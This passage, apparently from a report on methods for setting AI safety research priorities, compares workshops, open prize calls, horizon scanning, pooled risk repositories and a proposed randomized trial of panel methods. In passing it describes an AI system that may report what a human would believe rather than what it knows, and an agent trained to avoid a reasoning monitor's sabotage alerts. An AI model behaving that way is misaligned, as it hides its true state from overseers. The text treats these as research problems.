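The 2026 organisers write that they are encouraged by "a high level of expert agreement", but they report no vote and no measure of agreement. A participant who didn't object to a passage may have supported it, known little about it or had a more pressing objection to raise. The organisers could have learned more by asking everyone to score each priority privately before the final revision.

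Other organisations make it clearer whose view a document represents. The US National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a series of workshops held in 2024. The Academies distinguish such proceedings, in which each opinion belongs only to the person who expressed it, from consensus reports, in which a committee takes a joint position. An organiser with only one afternoon usually cannot honestly present the result as a joint position.

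### Open calls

All these organisers decided whom to ask. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, instead offered prizes for solutions to a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, even though a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong. The problem is how to train the system to report what it has worked out rather than what the person would believe.

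The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Its researchers judged each proposal by trying to describe a situation in which it would fail. They then grouped the proposals by strategy and published objections to each. This showed later researchers which approaches people had already tried and why they might not work, information that most agendas leave out.

An open call resembles a large nominal group in which an unknown student can compete with a professor. But all the entrants had read the same long description of the problem, which probably led many to similar strategies. Judging the contest also meant reading 197 proposals. The center didn't compare the results with what its own staff could have done in that time, so the contest's value for money is unknown. The approach suits a narrow problem with a clear test for bad answers. If a call asked for "the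 most important risks of AI", it would attract many entries, but the judges would have no good way to eliminate any of them.

Conservation scientists have a procedure that combines an open call with a meeting. William Sutherland and his colleagues used it in 2006 to find ecological questions that mattered to British policy. Representatives of government bodies, charities and universities canvassed their colleagues, consulting at least 654 people and collecting 1,003 questions. A two-day workshop then cut the list to 100.

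In the form that Sutherland and others later described, the procedure has five main steps:

1. The organisers invite people from different kinds of institution, and each of them collects questions from a wider network.
2. The organisers sort the questions by theme but keep the original wording.
3. Participants vote privately on the questions before they meet.
4. At the meeting, small groups take one theme each, merge duplicates, rewrite unclear questions and discard the weakest.
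5. Everyone meets to compare the survivors from different themes and vote on the final list.

The questions also have to be ones that a research team can answer, and the answers have to depend on facts rather than values. "How can we make AI safe?" would not qualify, but "Does a monitor that reads an AI agent's reasoning still catch sabotage after developers train the agent to avoid alerts?" would.

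None of the AI agendas discussed here combined all these steps. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came closest. Experts proposed the questions, facilitators merged them and experts scored the result, but there were only 15 participants and no wider call for questions. The Singapore meetings had enough participants but started from a draft and didn't report a vote. O'Brien and colleagues collected scores but didn't make an open call for questions.

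Sutherland's procedure separates producing ideas from judging them, and most people contribute before anyone can dominate a discussion. But participants can easily vote for a broad question that everyone understands over a strange one that only its author understands. Merging questions can make this worse by replacing specific questions with a vague one. Nobody has shown that the resulting questions lead to better research than questions chosen by a small committee.

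In 2018, Jucker and colleagues revisited a list of 100 questions about global conservation from a decade earlier. They asked experts how relevant each question still was and counted the review articles about it. Several questions that the experts considered highly relevant had received little attention, so publishing a research priority evidently doesn't ensure that anyone works on it.

### Pooling lists without a meeting

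An organiser can also collect ideas that people have already published, as Slattery and colleagues did for risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository's first version, in 2024, combined 777 risks from 43 frameworks and sorted them into 23 subdomains. The average framework covered only 34% of those subdomains, and the most complete one covered 70%.

This is good evidence for consulting several lists. If each list covered 34% of the subdomains independently, two would cover 56%, five would cover 87% and ten would cover 98%. Real lists overlap more because nearly all of them include the popular risks, so ten would cover somewhat less than 98%. Still, the twelve specialists could get a broad starting list in a few days without inviting anyone.

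The repository had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by the time Saeri and colleagues used it for their Delphi study. The number of subdomains had risen only from 23 to 24, with the addition of risks from several AI agents interacting. The categories may have been almost complete from the start, or people sorting new entries may tend to fit them into existing categories. The pooled list covers every subdomain because its makers derived the subdomains from the frameworks' lists, so it can't be used to identify a kind of risk that all 74 frameworks missed.

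Sorting also requires debatable choices. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under weapons or dangerous capabilities. The coders put each risk only in the category that seemed most relevant, so the number of entries in a category is a poor measure of how many risks belong there. It's an even worse measure of importance, since a risk may be mentioned often only because it is easy to write about. Pooling also misses unpublished knowledge, such as a weakness a company's staff recently discovered.

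Agendas that draw on the same earlier work may seem to confirm one another when they don't. The 2025 Singapore committee and O'Brien and colleagues both drew on overviews by Anwar and colleagues and by Reuel and colleagues. The Singapore committee also used work by Slattery. If a topic appears in all of these documents, several groups may have recognised its importance independently, or one group may have listed it and the others copied it. Authors could help readers tell the difference by marking which items came from earlier documents and which from their own participants.

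### What an agenda is for

The cases differ most in where the first ideas came from and what happened to them afterwards:

| Agenda | First ideas | Who merged them | How priorities were set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford workshop, 2017 | Talks and group discussion | Authors of the report | Vote by some participants |
| AI and crime, 2019 | Organisers' review, plus groups' additions | Organisers | Groups' rankings on four scales |
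| Forecasting AI progress, 2020 | Experts' written answers | Facilitators | Scores for importance and feasibility |
| Latent knowledge prize, 2022 | Open call | Judges | Search for cases in which a proposal fails |
| OECD expert group, 2023 | Staff draft, plus members' comments | Staff | Scores for importance and actionability |
| Reliability and security survey, 2025 | Literature, plus consultations | Researchers | Importance multiplied by tractability |
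| Singapore, 2025 and 2026 | Committee's draft from earlier documents | Committee and writers | Revision after comments |

The right choice among these procedures depends on what the organisers want. The latent knowledge prize was designed to find new ideas, so it would have succeeded if one of its 197 entries had solved the problem, whether or not the other entrants agreed. A group that wants new ideas should therefore keep unusual proposals and judge the agenda by its best few. It should also check proposals against earlier agendas, because participants may not know that an idea is old.

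Seeking agreement can conflict with seeking novelty. If a document has to satisfy competing companies and governments, its writers have good reason to remove a proposal that only one laboratory finds promising. The remaining proposals may be familiar, but they can still be valuable. Rival companies might share methods for testing dangerous abilities once they know that the others also want to, just as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. To show that a meeting produced agreement, organisers need private scores from before and after it, because the participants may have agreed already.

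An agenda can also give a decision legitimacy. An official who wants to fund research on monitoring AI agents can point to a document written with contributors from American companies, Chinese universities and several governments, instead of defending the choice alone. That legitimacy depends on who could take part and object, and hardly at all on how many ideas they had. A committee of four might write a better agenda in a week, but few governments would feel obliged to consider it.

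Funders need to know which topics to support first, how much to spend on them, and which to drop if the budget shrinks. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues comes closest to providing this because it specifies a sum of money and a period, although three or four raters per area are too few to justify fine distinctions. The Singapore documents cover far more topics but don't rank them. A funder could combine the two approaches by asking at least ten people to score every item in a broad agenda against a stated budget.

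Organisers sometimes claim several of these benefits at once, but they would do better to choose the main one before sending invitations. Those who mainly want new ideas should include outsiders among the twelve specialists and have everyone write before reading anyone else's draft. Those who mainly want legitimacy should worry more about which countries and institutions are not represented.

### A trial that would test the method

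A funder could test whether a structured method leads to better research by making the agenda part of an experiment. Suppose that it has money for small projects on monitoring AI agents. It recruits 102 researchers and randomly divides them into 34 panels of three. The trial could then run as follows:

1. The funder randomly assigns 17 panels to discuss the topic freely for three hours and agree on a favourite project. The other 17 spend the same time writing privately, reading one another's ideas, writing again and scoring the results anonymously. All the panels get the same background reading and the same access to language models.
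2. Every panel hands in its complete list. An editor who doesn't know which method it used rewrites the ideas in one format and removes any that are dangerous or far over budget.
3. Outside experts score the ideas without knowing where they came from.
4. The funder supports two projects from each panel: its favourite, and another drawn at random from the rest of its list.
5. Researchers who weren't on the panels carry out the projects, which the funder assigns to them at random. New reviewers score the results blind.
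6. Two years later, the funder checks whether other teams have reproduced the findings or used them.

The funder shouldn't ask everyone for ideas in advance. Doing so would provide a starting point for comparison, but it would also give the free-discussion panels a private writing stage, which is part of what the trial is testing.

Funding a random project from each panel's list, as well as its favourite, separates the quality of the panel's ideas from its skill at choosing among them. If the structured panels' random projects do better than those of the other panels, the method improved the ideas. If favourites do better than random projects from the same panel, panel members can recognise their better ideas. If they don't, the funder could select projects from the list at random.

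The 68 projects would take about 7,000 hours if each needed 103 hours, the average in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. At $75 an hour, that comes to roughly half a million dollars, about a twentieth of what O'Brien and colleagues asked people to imagine spending on a single area. The panels, editor and reviewers would cost extra.

As in a comparison of brainstorming methods, 17 panels per method would be enough to detect only a difference of at least one standard deviation. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 64 panels per method, or 384 researchers, so several funders would probably have to use the same protocol and pool their results. Comparing favourites with random projects needs fewer people because each panel supplies both kinds of project. With 34 pairs, the trial could detect an average gap of about half the standard deviation of the gaps.

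Projects this short favour ideas that produce quick results, such as a new test for AI agents, over theoretical work that might take years. The funder could reduce this problem by giving longer grants to a few randomly chosen projects from each method. It should also publish its measures of success before the first panel meets. Otherwise, supporters of either method would probably find a measure on which their method did better, whether novelty, usefulness, reproducibility or later use.
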